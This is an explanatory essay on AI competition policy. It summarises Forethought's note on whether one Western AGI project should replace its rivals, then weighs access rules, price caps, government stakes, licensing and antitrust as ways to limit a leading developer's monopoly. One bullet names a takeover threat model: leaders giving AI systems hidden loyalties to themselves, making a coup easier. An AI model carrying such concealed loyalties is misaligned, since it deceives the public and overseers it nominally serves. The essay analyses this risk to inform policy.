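*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares several competing Western AGI projects with the most extreme version of this concentration, a single project that replaces them all. A head start would not necessarily lead to a single project, but it could if every Western rival gave up.

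The note considers three main effects of having a single project:

- Racing. Western projects would no longer compete with each other, and pooling their compute might increase the US lead over China and leave more time to pause. But China might centralise and speed up in response. If beating China had been the reason for the project, pausing would also be politically difficult. Regulation could reduce racing between several companies, which might also compete to look safer.
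- Security. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would be a more valuable target. A large enough project might also have more people and buildings to protect than the smaller ones combined.
- Power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. The project would also be closer to the US government. Its leaders could more easily give AI systems hidden loyalties to themselves, which would make a coup more likely.

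Forethought calls the overall effect of centralisation very unclear, but its best guess is "probably net bad", mainly because centralisation would concentrate power. It doubts that formal checks and balances would restrain a project powerful enough to ignore them.

Forethought also explains how it could be wrong. Governments might be unable to secure several projects, or regulation might fail to control racing between them. China might lack the chips to respond. The danger from AI systems themselves might also outweigh the danger from the people controlling them. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Many people who favour a large lead think the risk is much higher, so they could accept Forethought's account of the dangers of concentrated power and still prefer a single project.

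The note rejects the argument that a single project is inevitable. If revenue is more than twice the cost of development, two companies can split the revenue and both make a profit. The note concludes that the design of the system matters more than the number of projects, since a well-governed single project could be much better than several badly regulated ones.

### Why a calm race and real competition are hard to combine

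A head start can end the race by driving out the rivals that would limit its holder's power. In the all-pay auction between two evenly matched developers, the rival stops competing only when the head start is worth as much as the whole prize. Customers then have no other supplier, and nobody else has similar systems or expertise.

Rivals could limit the monopoly by giving up the race for the most capable system and continuing to sell older ones. This might hold prices down fairly well, because the favoured developer could not charge much more for a routine task than a competitor selling a year-old model. It would do less to limit the developer's political power, since most of that power would come from owning the newest systems.

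A lead might also be long enough for safety work but too short for domination. Whether such a lead exists depends on the speed of progress. If the capability of AI systems doubles every year, a developer with a 12-month lead has systems twice as capable as its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its systems about 4,000 times as capable. The developer might still need all 12 months for safety work, so a backer that shortened the lead to prevent domination could leave too little time for that work.

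### Could rules limit the monopoly without ending the lead?

Access rules would require the favoured developer to sell its models to others on fair terms. Korinek and Vipra compare this to United States electricity law, which forbids utilities from charging similar customers different prices without good reason. Such a rule would do little to shorten the lead if it gave access only to companies that build ordinary products. Competing developers with access could train their own models on the leader's outputs or use its models in their research. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leader's best tools to stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

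Forethought describes a single project that would be allowed only to train and safety-test the basic models. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This is the most promising way to combine a lead with competition. The project would keep control of the most dangerous stage of development, and in Tsoy's model, having more customers would give it more reason to invest in safety. But whoever controlled the project might persuade the government to drop the sharing rules, whereas a company facing real competitors has to keep selling its models to survive.

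Price regulation would protect customers but might increase the lead. Regulators often let a utility charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a set return on its investments. If that return is 10 percent and borrowing costs 7 percent, the company gains $30 million a year from each extra $1 billion of data centres. Economists call this tendency to overbuild the Averch–Johnson effect. An AI developer could use the extra data centres to train its next model. A price cap would remove the incentive to overbuild and leave less money for compute, which might shorten the lead slightly. It would also make the market less attractive to new competitors. Either rule would be hard to apply to a product that changes every few months.

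Government stakes in AI companies would give taxpayers a share of the profits without shortening the lead. In June 2026, President Trump said the US government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the idea (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that Sam Altman had suggested giving US sovereign funds 5 percent of each leading AI company. Anthropic did not appear to have made a similar offer (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

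If the government owned a stake in only the favoured developer, rather than equal stakes in every company, it would have a financial reason to protect that developer's monopoly. If the monopoly added $1 trillion to the company's value, a 5 percent stake would gain $50 billion, which the government would lose if it let rivals catch up. Voting shares could give officials more influence over safety decisions, but they would also give the government more power.

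A licensed second developer would receive the favoured developer's technology and compete with it, much as a second source does in defence. This would shorten the lead, but the terms of the licence could control by how much. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell to other projects any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as additional chips.

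Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used to train leading models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months. If better algorithms also made each chip three times as useful every year, a tenfold gain would take about 11 months. The rule would then allow the two to nine months of safety work that Greenblatt expects from a company with little government support, but not the one to three years in his plan for a committed government. Faster progress would shorten the permitted lead further.

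Licensing could also give both developers' systems the same hidden flaws. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, suppose the early company keeps 65 percent of the market. If the two systems' risks are independent, a company gains about 0.10 by releasing early, slightly less than it loses, so an agreement to test first could hold. If the systems are identical, the gain is 0.12 and each company would break the agreement. A second developer that used a different method would be a better check on the first, but licensing would not produce one.

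Some competition measures would reduce the favoured developer's lead much more than others. Stopping it from buying its rivals would keep them independent without slowing the developer down much. The rules would also have to cover arrangements that resemble a takeover, such as the 2024 deal Korinek and Vipra describe, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection alongside a $650 million licensing agreement. Breaking up the favoured developer, or making it publish its research, would shorten or end its lead.

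Courts may also act too late. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not order remedies until September 2025. According to Korinek and Vipra, the strictest rules in the EU's Digital Markets Act apply only after a company has met the criteria for a dominant platform for three years. An AI developer could gain a decisive advantage in less time than that. US law also doesn't forbid a monopoly that a company wins by making a better product, and a government that wanted its favourite to dominate could choose not to sue.

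Competition law can make a head start seem more necessary by discouraging developers from slowing down together. Felstead explains that an agreement to pause development could look like an illegal restriction of output, and that sharing safety information could raise similar problems. Felstead proposes legal protection for some kinds of safety cooperation, based on existing exceptions for joint research and information sharing. If developers could lawfully pause together, they would not need a lead over each other in order to pause. Regulators would still have to watch for companies using a safety agreement as cover for limiting supply and raising prices.
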